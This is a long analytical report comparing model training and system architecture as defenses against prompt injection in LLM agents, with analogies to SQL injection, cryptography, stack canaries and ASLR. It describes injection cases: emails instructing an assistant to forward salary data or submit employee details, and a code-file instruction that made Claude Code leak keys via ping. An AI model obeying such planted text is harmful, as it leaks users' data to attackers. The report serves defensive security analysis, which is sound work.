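# Should Model Robustness or System Architecture Carry the Defense Against Prompt Injection?

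## Prompt injection and the two proposed answers

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model. The attacker puts instructions in text that the model is given to process, such as a web page or an email, and the model carries them out. The name comes from Simon Willison's blog post *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022). A day earlier, Riley Goodside had shown that OpenAI's GPT-3 would ignore a request to translate a sentence into French if the sentence itself contained an instruction to ignore the request.

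In 2022, a successful prompt injection usually just made a model write something silly. Language models now read mail, run code and make payments, so the same kind of attack can leak a file or move money. Engineers disagree about where the defense belongs. Some expect training, with some filtering around the model, to make successful attacks rare enough for deployment. Others want fixed rules in the surrounding software and hold that nothing else provides security.

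An agent is a language model that can call tools. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how one works. The model receives a prompt from the developer and another from the user. It then writes a tool call, which names a function and its arguments. Ordinary software executes the function and adds the result to everything the model has received so far, and the model reads all of it again before writing the next call.

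Suppose a user asks an email assistant to summarize an inbox. The assistant calls a mail tool, which returns several ordinary messages and one from a stranger. The stranger's message tells the assistant to first find the document with this year's salaries and forward it to an outside address. If the model's next output is a call to the forwarding tool, the software sends the document. The attacker needed only an email address and didn't have to break into the mail server. This is an *indirect* prompt injection because the instruction arrived in an email the assistant retrieved, not in the user's request.

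Real attacks are often less blunt. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces an email that outside researchers reported in 2025. It reads like a colleague's follow-up about restructuring materials, lists a few chores, and mentions in passing that the recipient's assistant is fully authorized to look up an employee's name and address and submit them to a compliance system. In testing, the attack worked half the time when the user asked ChatGPT to do deep research on the day's emails.

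### Why the model confuses instructions with data

A model receives the developer's rules, the user's request and the stranger's email as one sequence of tokens, which are short pieces of text. Markers separate the parts, but the markers are also tokens, and the model treats them as boundaries only because it was trained to.

Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024) showed in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* that a model can act on a request in an email even when no one is attacking it. They set up Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, as an email client, told it never to act on requests found in emails, and asked for a summary. One email, from someone planning a team event, asked the recipient to send back a confirmation, and the model called the function that sends mail.

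They also measured how well models separate instructions from data. They gave a model a task, such as judging the sentiment of a paragraph, and added an unrelated question, such as what a group of crows is called. They put the question among the instructions in one prompt and inside the paragraph in another. A model that separates instructions from data should say "murder" only in the first case. Of the questions a model answers when they are among the instructions, the separation score is the share whose answers are missing from its output when they are inside the paragraph. On a dataset of 9,160 examples, none of the 2024 models scored high, and prompting and fine-tuning either helped little or made the models less useful. Those models are old now, but models still receive instructions and data as a single sequence of tokens.

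Databases once had a similar weakness, called SQL injection. Web applications query their databases in a language called SQL, and careless programmers built each query by inserting a visitor's input directly into a string. Willison's example begins `select * from users where username = '` and continues with whatever the visitor typed. A visitor who typed `'; drop table users;` closed the quotation and added a command that deletes the table. A parameterized query prevents this. The programmer writes `select * from users where username = ?` and sends the visitor's text separately. The database fixes the structure of the command before the text arrives, so it treats anything the visitor types as a username to search for.

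Willison hoped in 2022 for "parameterized prompts" that would do the same for language models. By April 2023 he had added a note that they looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the current architecture. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) explain the obstacle in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*: SQL has a grammar that lets a parser tell code from data, and natural language does not. Some interfaces do have separate slots for trusted and untrusted text. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses one that puts untrusted text in its own type of message, and a well-written software library ensures that the text cannot break out of it. But this guarantees only the formatting. The model still predicts its next token from both slots together, and attackers imitate the delimiters or invent a fake earlier answer to mislead it.

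Even better-engineered slots would leave another difficulty, because an agent often has to act on something it has read, whereas a database never has to obey the contents of a username field. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that summarizes a bug tracker entry, learns from it that the problem depends on a second entry, and sensibly summarizes both. A tool's documentation is also an instruction from outside, and the agent cannot use the tool without it.

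For these reasons, David C calls the SQL comparison dangerous in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025. He prefers to think of a "confused deputy", a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using its privileges on their behalf. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he argues that a language model is "inherently confusable" and that developers who cannot tolerate the remaining risk should perhaps not use one.

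### Two kinds of defense, and how to measure them

A model-level defense changes the model's behavior, chiefly by training. Developers insert injections into training examples and teach the model to prefer the answer it would have given without them. Many products also add a classifier, a second model that reads incoming text or proposed actions and flags apparent attacks. Chen and colleagues count such detectors as system-level defenses because they sit outside the agent's model. This report groups them with training because a classifier is also a trained model and stops an attack only with some probability.

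A system-level defense, as meant here, limits what the agent can read, do or send. One example is a sandbox, an enclosed environment in which the agent can reach only approved files and network addresses. Another is a policy, a set of rules about permitted actions, with a program called a reference monitor that checks each tool call before it takes effect. David C relays a rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model processes text from some party, its privileges drop to those of that party. The email assistant therefore has only a stranger's rights while it reads a stranger's mail, so it cannot forward the salary document. Even if the attack fools the model completely, the forwarding call fails. This guarantee is deterministic, meaning that it holds whatever the model outputs, provided that the policy and the code enforcing it are correct.

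Defenses are usually measured by the attack success rate, which is the share of either injection attempts or tested scenarios in which the attacker reaches the goal. The two rates can differ widely because an attacker who can try a scenario many times needs to succeed only once, so a rate means little without the number of attempts. How the attacks were chosen also matters. A static benchmark is a fixed set of attacks chosen without reference to the defense being tested, while an adaptive attack is devised or optimized against that particular defense.

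Much of the evidence comes from *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a test environment with simulated office, Slack, travel and banking applications. It combines 97 user tasks with attacker goals to make 629 security cases. After each run, code inspects the applications to check whether the agent completed the user's task and whether the attacker achieved their goal.

Debenedetti and colleagues warned that it is extremely easy to build a defense that stops any specific attack, and they intended others to add adaptive attacks to AgentDojo. Many researchers have run only the attacks that came with it. Narisetty and colleagues point out that most of the headline results for system-level defenses also rely only on those attacks, so neither side can assume that a low attack success rate on AgentDojo shows a defense would withstand adaptive attacks.

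### The case for architecture

Willison made the argument five days after he proposed the name, in *You can’t solve AI security problems with more AI* (2022). A filter that works 99% of the time would be excellent against accidents, because accidents do not study the filter. Attackers do. "If there is a 1% gap in your protection they will find it," he wrote, and he demanded "absolute guarantees" that a mitigation will work. (How fast an attacker finds the gap depends on the arithmetic of repeated attempts.)

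In June 2025, Willison returned to SQL to answer the common objection that no security measure works every time. Parameterized queries do work every time when programmers apply them correctly. If a programmer forgets one, the mistake is in a specific place in the code, and correcting it restores full protection. By contrast, after developers train a model against one successful email attack, they have no way of knowing which other wordings still succeed.

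*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers from Google, Nvidia and several universities, among others, states the position in its most general form. In it, Christodorescu and colleagues argue that agent software should treat the model the way an operating system treats every program, as untrusted and subject to limits enforced from outside. The advantage is that the same check applies whether a bad action comes from a planted instruction, an ordinary error or a misaligned goal of the model's own. They use the example of the no-execute bit, a hardware mark that prevents a processor from running data as code, and ask what memory protection anyone could build on it if it worked only with some probability.

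The guarantee is only as good as its policy, though, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* itself describes a policy that failed. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asked for human approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown destinations, but its developers had mistakenly put `ping`, which tests whether a server responds, on the list of commands that needed no approval. An instruction hidden in a code file made the agent read secret keys and ping an address that contained them, and looking up that address sent the keys to the attacker. Willison could fairly answer that this kind of failure is preferable because removing `ping` from the list closes that route for certain. But removing it doesn't show which other commands on the list can send data out. Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026) reports a talk in which Ariel Fogel, a security researcher,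 said that lists of approved commands had made some attacks easier because the commands the attacker needed were already on them.

### The case for training

OpenAI, which relies heavily on training, wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection, much like scams on the web, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (Fortune, 2025). It claims that the remaining risk can become small enough to accept, and the trend gives this claim some support. Early attackers could steer a visiting model with a plain instruction in a Wikipedia article. According to OpenAI, attackers now write elaborate emails about restructuring because models have become less vulnerable to such plain instructions.

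In the 2024 tests on AgentDojo, more capable models tended to be easier to attack, partly because weak models failed at the attacker's task as well as the user's. Later work shows that training can make models harder to attack. Chen and colleagues report a model that an attacker with 800 attempts per scenario could compromise in 8.8% of AgentDojo scenarios, compared with 78.8% for the best-defended earlier model. The model showed no noticeable loss in performance on ordinary tasks.

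The training side's best argument is that rules can stop an agent from doing useful work. A user who tells an email assistant to deal with whatever is urgent is asking it to take direction from the inbox, and a rule strict enough to block a stranger's injected instructions may also block a colleague's reasonable request. Wang and colleagues surveyed 78 papers and found that most defenses and benchmarks overlook tasks of this sort, in which the right action depends on what the agent reads along the way. A defense can therefore score well by blocking content that a real task requires. They also tested eight defenses and found that those that police actions could use up to three times the baseline computation, or refused so early that the agent was useless for complex work. Filters on the text failed against sophisticated attacks. *Learning to Inject*, a 2026 paper on automated attacks, also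 objects to the loss of usefulness in agents that must fix their whole plan before they read anything untrusted. It grants that this design keeps injections out of the plan, but argues that it sacrifices the flexibility people want from an agent.

OpenAI compares an agent to a customer-service employee who can grant refunds. Customers lie to these employees, sometimes successfully, but companies still hire them without proof that they can't be deceived. OpenAI expects that a sufficiently intelligent model will eventually resist manipulation better than a human would.

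Schneier, in *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, replies that current models are "far more gullible than people" and fall for flattery and false urgency that would not fool a third-grader. The Decoder objects that scams exploit human inattention, while prompt injection exploits a technical flaw. That seems the weaker reply, because a company that has lost its data cares how often deception works and how much damage it does, whatever the mechanism. A more serious difference is that an attacker can test a thousand drafts of an email on a private copy of the assistant and send the best one to everyone who uses it, but cannot practice on a clerk that way. Even in OpenAI's comparison, a deterministic system caps the refunds the clerk can give.

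### The position in between

Taken to its conclusion, the comparison supports using both layers, and OpenAI uses it that way. ChatGPT combines safety training with a check called Safe Url, which is meant to detect when information from a conversation is about to go to a third party, and then asks the user or blocks the transfer. Proponents of architectural defenses also leave room for training. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls robust models insufficient on their own, and Willison allowed in 2022 that a 95% mitigation may be good enough for some applications. Security engineers call the combination defense in depth, meaning several defenses arranged so that one failure does not by itself cause the harm.

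The advice to "use both" leaves open how much to rely on each layer. In OpenAI's description, training defeats most attacks, and Safe Url covers the rare case in which the agent believes the attacker. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) instead relies mainly on the system's design, which it calls the "skeleton and backbone", and needs the model to resist injection only in narrow sub-tasks with structured inputs. Both approaches use both layers, yet they give different answers about the salary document. A rule has to stop the document from leaving if the assistant believes the stranger's email, and the model has to refuse if the rules have a gap. Whoever gives the assistant access to the document has to decide which of the two must hold when the other fails.

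## When a defense that sometimes fails can count as secure

Occasional failure can't be Willison's whole objection to a filter that works 99% of the time, because cryptography occasionally fails too. Suppose a bank accepts a payment order only if it carries a valid 128-bit authentication code. A forger who picks a code at random has a 2⁻¹²⁸ chance, about 3 in 10³⁹, of getting the order accepted. Engineers still call the scheme secure because of where that probability comes from.

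The bank and its customer share a secret key, chosen at random, and compute the code from the key and the text of the order. Cryptographers assume that nobody without the key can produce the right code appreciably more often than by guessing. They have not proved this assumption, but they state it exactly and have spent decades trying to refute it in public. Given the assumption, they can calculate a forger's chance of success. That chance stays the same however the forger words the order, even if the forger knows the algorithm, because the only random choice in the calculation is the defender's choice of key.

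The guarantee also survives repetition. A forger who somehow submitted 2⁸⁰ orders, far more than any bank could process, would succeed with a probability of about 2⁻⁴⁸, or one in 280 trillion. Cryptographers call a failure chance negligible if it shrinks faster than the inverse of any polynomial as the key gets longer. Multiplying such a chance by any feasible number of attempts leaves it negligible. Each extra bit of key and code halves the forger's chance and costs the bank almost nothing. (Address randomization, which loads a program at a secret random place in memory, gets its failure rate in the same way from a much smaller secret.)

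An attack success rate is an average over the attacks that someone chose to test. It does not depend on a secret key, and a real attacker can use other attacks. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the measured usefulness of the detectors in AgentDojo depends on the benchmark's mix of attacks. Studies of prompt injection also differ in their agents, attack sets and definitions of success, so their rates may not be comparable.

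### Repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, and the attacker succeeds at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. With Willison's 1% gap, an attacker has a 63% chance of succeeding within 100 attempts and is nearly certain to succeed within 1,000.

Real results tend to rise more slowly than this. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it published a chart of attack success after 1, 10 and 100 attempts, from tests by the security firm Gray Swan. The formula, starting from the 4.7% at one attempt, overshoots the other two values:

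| Attempts | Predicted if attempts are independent | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% (starting value) | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38.2% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99.2% | 63.0% |

The most likely reason is that some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. If each attempt has a 47% chance of succeeding in one of ten scenarios and no chance in the other nine, the average success rate after one attempt is 4.7%. After ten attempts, the attacker has almost certainly succeeded in the weak scenario, so the average is about 10%, and it stays there however many more attempts the attacker makes. The chance that a scenario survives k attempts, (1 − p)ᵏ, is a convex function of p, so its average over scenarios with different values of p is higher than its value at the average p. Similar attacks flatten the curve further, because a scenario that resists one wording will probably resist a close variant.

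The Opus 4.5 figures fit this explanation. If each percentage is a share of scenarios, 66.4% were still unbroken after ten attempts, and the next 90 attempts broke 44% of those. That is about 0.65% of the remaining scenarios per attempt, down from 4.7% on the first, because earlier attempts had already broken the easy scenarios.

A browser test of the same model shows the effect more strongly. Anthropic ran ten attack strings in each of 389 scenarios, without extra safeguards and with "extended thinking", a mode in which the model reasons at length before it acts. The attacks succeeded in 6.40% of attempts. If the attempts had been independent, at least one attack would have succeeded in 48% of scenarios, but this happened in only 18.77%. In those scenarios, roughly a third of attempts worked.

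Narisetty and colleagues cite the Opus 4.5 curve as a failure probability that climbs "toward certainty under repetition". But the curve flattens, so the probability need not reach certainty. This counts in favor of training, since a model could in principle be immune in most scenarios. However, the attacker often chooses the scenario. Someone who wants any company's salary document will look for the assistant with the weakest setup, so the average over scenarios understates that attacker's chances. Attackers can also rehearse on a private copy of the agent, which makes it hard for a defender to cap the number of attempts.

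Willison (2025), in *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult*, read the chart as showing that a single attempt succeeds one time in 20, and that an attacker with ten attempts succeeds one time in three. He concluded that developers must still design applications as if a motivated attacker will get through.

### Which attacks the Opus 4.5 figures describe

Writers disagree about what Gray Swan measured. Narisetty and colleagues attribute the three figures to Shade, Gray Swan's adaptive attack tool, in coding tasks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the model gives different results for that test. With extended thinking, the figures are 0.3% at one attempt and 10.0% at 200. Without it, they are 0.7% and 17.5%. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* cites a Gray Swan benchmark but doesn't identify the type of attack.

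The benchmark, Agent Red Teaming, consists of attacks that Gray Swan selected from a competition among thousands of expert attackers because they worked on several models. The system card charts one version with only indirect injections and another that adds direct injections, in which the user is the attacker, and jailbreaks, which try to get a model past its safety training. The 4.7%, 33.6% and 63.0% probably belong to the combined version, because Anthropic's system card for the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, puts Opus 4.5 at 16.5% after 100 attempts on the indirect version. Gray Swan and Anthropic had corrected grading errors in the meantime, but those errors would have to be very large to explain the gap.

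For the email assistant, 16.5% is probably a better guide than 63.0%, because a stranger who can only send mail is limited to indirect injections. Newer Claude models do better on such tests. But the 16.5% figure covers only 19 scenarios, and the attackers had not optimized their attacks against Opus 4.5 specifically. In the Shade coding test, where the attacker does adapt, thezvi notes in *Claude Opus 4.5* that most attacks still fail after 200 attempts, but advises users to plan for containing the damage when one succeeds.

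### What a clean test result supports

Sometimes no attack succeeds during testing. If the true success rate is p, the chance of seeing no successes in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, which statisticians use as a 95% upper bound on p. After 300 trials without a success, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. Supporting a claim of one in a million takes three million such trials, and no feasible amount of testing could support a claim of 2⁻¹²⁸.

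The bound requires the trials to be independent and to come from the same population as the attacks the defender will face. Repeated runs of one scenario are not independent. A thousand runs of one email against one assistant show how often that email succeeds, but provide very little evidence about other emails.

Opus 4.5 illustrates both problems. In Anthropic's first computer-use test, in which the model operates a graphical interface, Shade had 200 attempts at each goal and never succeeded against the model with extended thinking. The percentages for other models and settings at 200 attempts are all multiples of one-fourteenth, which suggests 14 goals and therefore 2,800 attempts. If all 2,800 were independent, the upper bound would be about 0.1%. If attempts at the same goal always had the same outcome, there would effectively be only 14 trials, and the bound would be about 20%.

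The correct bound lies between these extremes. Survey statisticians divide the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of trials per group and ρ is the correlation within a group. A modest correlation of 0.1 would make 2,800 attempts equivalent to about 134 independent ones, which puts the upper bound at roughly 2%.

All of these bounds apply only to the attacker used in the test. Because the score of zero left no room to measure progress, Anthropic and Gray Swan built a stronger attacker. Against the same model, again with extended thinking and without safeguards, it succeeded on 28.0% of first attempts and reached 78.6% of goals within 200 attempts. Anthropic adds that the test scenarios are simplified, that the model always encounters the injection, and that success rates in real deployments would probably be lower. Even so, the jump from 0% to 28.0% came from changing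 the attacker, and no formula applied to the first results could have predicted it.

### Adding a second layer

Defense in depth lowers the failure rate only when one layer stops attacks that another misses. Suppose a classifier misses 10% of attacks and the model obeys 10% of all attacks. The combined failure rate is the classifier's 10% multiplied by the share of those missed attacks that the model obeys. That share is also 10%, giving a combined rate of 1%, only if the layers fail independently. If exactly the same attacks beat both, the combined rate is still 10%.

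The two layers will probably miss some of the same attacks. A classifier that looks for suspicious commands may pass the email about restructuring for the same reason the model treats it as legitimate. An attacker who knows about both layers can also search for a single text that gets past them together.

Anthropic's browser results show how much the second factor can vary. An adaptive attacker with 100 attempts per environment achieved an 8.0% success rate against Opus 4.5 alone. Adding the original safeguards reduced this only to 7.6%, so they stopped about one in 20 of the attacks that would have beaten the model. With improved safeguards the rate was 1.4%, a reduction of more than four-fifths. (These included a new system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, so part of the gain may come from changed behavior in the model itself.)

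A second layer can also become less effective as the attacker keeps trying. In the stronger computer-use test, safeguards cut the success rate of a first attempt against Opus 4.5 with extended thinking from 28.0% to 17.3%, a reduction of 38%. After 200 attempts, the reduction was only 18%, from 78.6% to 64.3%, which apparently means the attacker reached nine goals instead of 11.

VentureBeat reports a larger gain for two Meta guardrails, a classifier and a program that audits the agent's behavior. Together they lowered attack success on AgentDojo from 17.6% to 1.75%. The combined figure doesn't show whether the two guardrails fail on the same inputs, and a static benchmark is poorly suited to testing this.

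A correct deterministic rule prevents the outcomes it covers, even if the other layers fail and no matter how many emails the stranger sends. If the assistant's software blocks all attachments to addresses outside the company, the salary document can't leave as an attachment. But the rule doesn't stop an email from making the assistant delete messages or paste the salaries into the body of a reply. Only the probabilistic layers protect against those outcomes.

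### A certificate for small changes

Machine learning has produced at least one probabilistic guarantee similar to those in cryptography. It applies to adversarial images, whose pixels have been changed slightly to make a classifier give the wrong label. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter add random Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, classify each copy and return the most common label. A small change to the original image can change the label counts by only a limited amount, because the noisy copies of the changed image largely overlap with those of the original.

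Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise. Let p₁ be a lower bound on the probability of the winning label and p₂ an upper bound on the probability of the runner-up. The answer then stays the same for every change smaller than

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The size of a change is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.99 and p₂ = 0.01, the radius R is about 1.16.

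The probabilities have to be estimated. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies of each image and a confidence level of 99.9%, which leaves a 0.1% chance that an unlucky draw of noise produces a false certificate. As with the bank's key, the defender supplies the randomness. The certificate covers every change within the radius, including those no one has thought of.

The guarantee covers only a small radius. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, the method classified 49% of test images correctly with a certified radius of 0.5, where pixel values run from 0 to 1. An attacker could reach that limit by changing one color value of one pixel by half its range.

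Prompt injection does not fit this framework well, because the attacker isn't limited to small changes and can write an entire email. A certificate covering all texts within five words of some harmless message would not cover an email written from scratch. Small edits can also change the meaning. Deleting "not" from "do not forward this document" changes what a good assistant should do, so a guarantee that both sentences get the same response would guarantee a wrong response to at least one of them.

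Progress on text has been correspondingly modest. *CluCERT* (2025), which proposes a smoothing method for language models, describes the use of smoothing on text as limited. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) certifies the image in a prompt and leaves the text to future work.

*Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) comes closer to free text. It studies SmoothLLM, a jailbreak defense that makes several randomly altered copies of a prompt and takes a majority vote over the model's responses. The attacks append an optimized string of characters to a harmful request. SmoothLLM's original guarantee assumed that changing at least k characters of the string always breaks the attack, while the paper's guarantee allows for rare exceptions. The number of copies that defeat the attack follows a binomial distribution, so if each copy has an 80% chance of defeating it, a majority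 of 11 copies will do so 98.8% of the time.

Here the failures are independent for a given prompt, because the defender draws each alteration separately. But α depends on the attack. Gibberish an optimizer has tuned character by character may stop working after a few typos, whereas a plausible email about restructuring remains readable. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026), which does discuss prompt injection, also calls the existing certified defenses "limited".

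### A proof that leaves the model out

The most complete recent guarantee comes from *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026). It assumes that the attacker decides which texts the model obeys and when, so it doesn't depend on how often the model resists. The agent must fix its plan before it reads anything untrusted, and a trusted monitor checks every tool call. Dongol compares this agent with an imaginary one that has the same plan and monitor but never obeys untrusted text. The real agent counts as secure if injections reveal nothing about the user's data that an attacker couldn't also have learned from the imaginary one.

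In one example, Alice asks for a summary of an email. The agent looks up her account number and then reads the email, which contains an instruction to fetch a web address with that number in it. The attacker receives the number if the agent can still fetch web pages, but the call fails if the monitor withdraws that tool as soon as the agent reads the email. Dongol proves more generally that an agent is secure in this sense if, no later than the first untrusted read, the monitor permanently withdraws every tool an injection could call. Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks mathematical proofs, verified the argument. The guarantee holds no matter how many emails an attacker sends.

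The theorem holds only if each injection causes at most one call and the model obeys on a schedule fixed in advance, which excludes a model whose obedience depends on a secret it has read. The attacker may see which messages leave the agent and in what order, but not their exact timing. An agent that must reply to an email after reading it can't use this defense if the monitor has withdrawn the sending tool.

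In another of Dongol's examples, Alice approves the exact text of each reply, so an injected call can send only what she approved. But if the model tries to send a secret that matches the approved reply, the message goes out one step early, and an attacker who can time the message learns that the secret matches the reply.

Dongol also finds that tools that are secure separately can be insecure together. The summarizing agent is secure with only the inbox or only the web tool, but leaks when it has both. The analysis treats the effect of training as an assumption. If a developer relies on marking untrusted text and asking the model to ignore instructions inside it, the agent is secure only if the model does ignore them, which the proof can't establish for a real model.

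The definition covers only leaks. An agent could satisfy it and still delete every message in Alice's inbox on a stranger's instruction, as long as the stranger learned nothing from the deletion.

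## Stack canaries and address randomization: defenses that raise an attacker's cost

Most phones, laptops and servers rely on stack canaries and address space layout randomization, two defenses that work only while an attacker fails to guess a secret number. Researchers have been attacking both for more than 20 years, so both are well-documented precedents for deploying a security measure that sometimes fails.

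Stack canaries and address randomization both defend against buffer overflows. A program written in C sets aside a fixed stretch of memory, called a buffer, for incoming data, and C doesn't check whether the data fits. If the program copies a 100-byte request into a 64-byte buffer, the last 36 bytes overwrite whatever lies next to the buffer. On the stack, where a program keeps the working data of the functions it is running, the neighboring data includes a return address, the location where the processor continues when the current function finishes.

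An attacker who sends a long enough request can overwrite that address. In the classic attack, the request also contains machine code and the new address points to it, so the program runs the attacker's instructions with the program's privileges. As in prompt injection, data that the program should only process ends up controlling it. The Morris worm made the technique notorious in 1988.

### The canary

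*StackGuard* (Cowan, Pu and colleagues, 1998) modifies a C compiler so that the programs it produces detect this attack. The compiler places a number, called a canary, between each function's buffers and its return address. An overflow writes consecutive bytes, so it normally can't reach the return address without overwriting the canary. Just before the function returns, the program compares the canary with its original value and halts if they differ. StackGuard chooses the values at random when the program starts, so an attacker has to find out the correct canary to write it back.

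StackGuard's developers collected working exploits for eight programs and recompiled the programs with StackGuard. All eight exploits failed, including two for flaws that became public after StackGuard was finished. But the exploits for Perl and SuperProbe overwrote data other than the return address, and they failed only because StackGuard had slightly shifted the contents of memory. Both worked again after the developers adjusted them for the shift.

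Cowan (1997) had already conceded on the Bugtraq mailing list that StackGuard protects only the return address and stops most attacks but not all. He was replying to Steve Bellovin, who remembered an early Unix login program whose input buffer was next to the flag that recorded whether the user had logged in. An overflow there could change the flag without overwriting a return address.

Another version of StackGuard used a tool called MemGuard to make each return address read-only while its function was running, so it didn't depend on a secret canary that an attacker might guess. But a compilation that normally took 1.83 seconds took 1.96 seconds with canaries and 96.2 seconds with the most complete version of MemGuard. Cowan and colleagues suggested running programs with canaries and switching to MemGuard only after detecting an attack.

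### Randomized addresses

Operating systems later adopted a fixed rule, enforced in hardware by the no-execute bit, that a program may write to a region of memory or run code from it, but not both. Attackers could no longer run code they had sent in a request, so they pointed the return address at code the program had already loaded, which the rule allowed. A convenient target was `system()`, a function in the standard C library that runs any command passed to it.

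Address space layout randomization hides the location of a program's existing code. PaX, a project that produces security patches for Linux, released it in 2001. On 32-bit Intel machines, PaX shifts three regions of memory by separate random amounts when a program starts. The shifts for the main program and the shared libraries each have 16 random bits, and the shift for the stack has 24. It adds no code to check for attacks. If an attacker guesses an address wrong, the processor jumps to a location with nothing useful in it, and the program usually crashes.

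The attacker's chance of success depends on N, the number of bits they have to guess. If the layout changes after every attempt, the attempts are independent, and the chance of success within x attempts is 1 − (1 − 2⁻ᴺ)ˣ. If the layout stays the same, the attacker can rule out wrong guesses, and the chance is x/2ᴺ.

Shacham, Page and colleagues (2004), in *On the Effectiveness of Address-Space Randomization*, tried guessing a randomized address on an Apache web server to which they had added an overflow modeled on a real one. Each request replaced the return address with a guess at the location of `usleep()`, a library function that makes a program pause. A wrong guess crashed the process and closed the connection at once, while a correct guess made the connection hang for 16 seconds. Functions in a library stay at fixed distances from one another, so finding `usleep()` also gave the location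 of `system()`, which a further request could use to run any command.

Shacham and colleagues had to search only the 16 randomized bits of the library region's address, or 65,536 possibilities. Apache replaced each crashed process with one that had the same layout, so the search needed about 32,768 guesses on average. In ten trials it took between 29 and 810 seconds, averaging 216. The two machines shared a fast local network and Apache ran up to 150 processes at once, so an attack over the internet would probably have been slower. They still concluded that on 32-bit machines this kind of randomization did little more than slightly slow the spread of worms.

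Changing the layout after every crash would have added only one bit of security, because an attacker who can't rule out wrong guesses needs 2ᴺ attempts on average instead of about 2ᴺ⁻¹, where N is the number of random bits. A longer secret helps much more, because every added bit doubles the work. Shacham and colleagues expected 64-bit machines to have at least 40 random bits, which would lengthen their attack from 216 seconds to about 115 years. *Hacking Blind* (Bittau, Belay and colleagues, 2014) reports only 28 bits for 64-bit Linux, for which the same calculation gives about ten days.

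Ten days of crashes ought to attract attention, and PaX recommends software that detects crashes and reacts to them. Shacham and colleagues doubted that this would work well. If the software shuts the server down, an attacker can take a site offline at will. Blocking the sender's address doesn't stop someone who controls thousands of hijacked computers. If the software reacts only to ten crashes a minute, the attacker can make nine guesses a minute without triggering it. However, that limit is adequate if the secret is long enough. At nine guesses a minute, searching 16 bits takes about two and a half days on average, while searching 28 bits takes about 28 years.

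### Attacks that avoid guessing the whole secret

A 64-bit canary on Linux has 56 random bits, because its first byte is always zero. That leaves about 7 × 10¹⁶ possible values, but if the server keeps restarting with the same canary, an attacker can guess it one byte at a time in at most 7 × 256 = 1,792 guesses.

The attacker makes the overflow just long enough to replace one unknown byte. If the server crashes, the guess was wrong, and the attacker tries another of the 256 possible values. If the server stays up, the attacker keeps that byte and starts on the next. According to *DynaGuard* (Petsios, 2015), Ben Hawkes presented the technique at a conference in 2006. Bittau and colleagues extended it to the return address behind the canary, which reveals the randomized layout. On 64-bit Linux, guessing the address byte by byte takes about 640 requests on average, compared with about 134 million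 for guessing it all at once. Their automated tool took control of three test servers in under 20 minutes each, without a copy of the program it was attacking.

The original probability was correct for an attacker who has to guess the whole canary at once. But if a server keeps the same canary after each crash, the attacker can guess its seven bytes one at a time. Re-randomization is therefore much more valuable here than against Shacham's attack. If the canary changes after every crash, the bytes already guessed are useless, and the attacker has to guess all 56 bits at once. Bittau and colleagues recommended fresh random values after each crash. They noted that Windows was less exposed because it has no equivalent of the Unix operation that copies a running process.

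An attacker doesn't need to guess the canary or a library address if another bug lets them read it from the program's memory. One leaked library address reveals the position of the whole library. The PaX documentation acknowledges that attacks which depend on knowing addresses then succeed "with 100% reliability". Poor implementation can also undermine randomization. Marco Gisbert (2016), in *Exploiting Linux And PaX ASLRS Weaknesses On 32 And 64 Bit Systems*, lists a weakness that allowed attackers to bypass full randomization on 64-bit Linux in less than a second.

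These defenses have still made attacks harder. In the 1990s, an attacker could take over a machine with one overflow and published instructions. Against a well-configured 64-bit server, an attacker now usually also needs a bug that reveals the contents of memory. Failed attempts tend to crash the program, which administrators can notice. Most Linux distributions now turn randomization on by default, according to Ubuntu's *Address Space Layout Randomization (ASLR)*.

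But the overflow remains, and an attacker can still use it to crash the program. Cowan and colleagues said that StackGuard turned a takeover into a mild disruption of service, which gave developers time to fix the bug in the next regular release.

### Removing the bug

Memory-safe languages prevent most of these errors. In Rust, the compiler rejects many programs that could misuse memory, and a running program stops instead of writing past the end of an array. Programmers can bypass some of these protections in blocks marked "unsafe", which make up about 4% of the Rust code in Android.

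Google has been writing more of Android in Rust for several years. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that memory-safety bugs fell below 20% of Android's vulnerabilities for the first time in 2025. The number of these bugs also fell, from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024 (The Hacker News, 2025), so the drop in share isn't simply due to an increase in other kinds of bugs.

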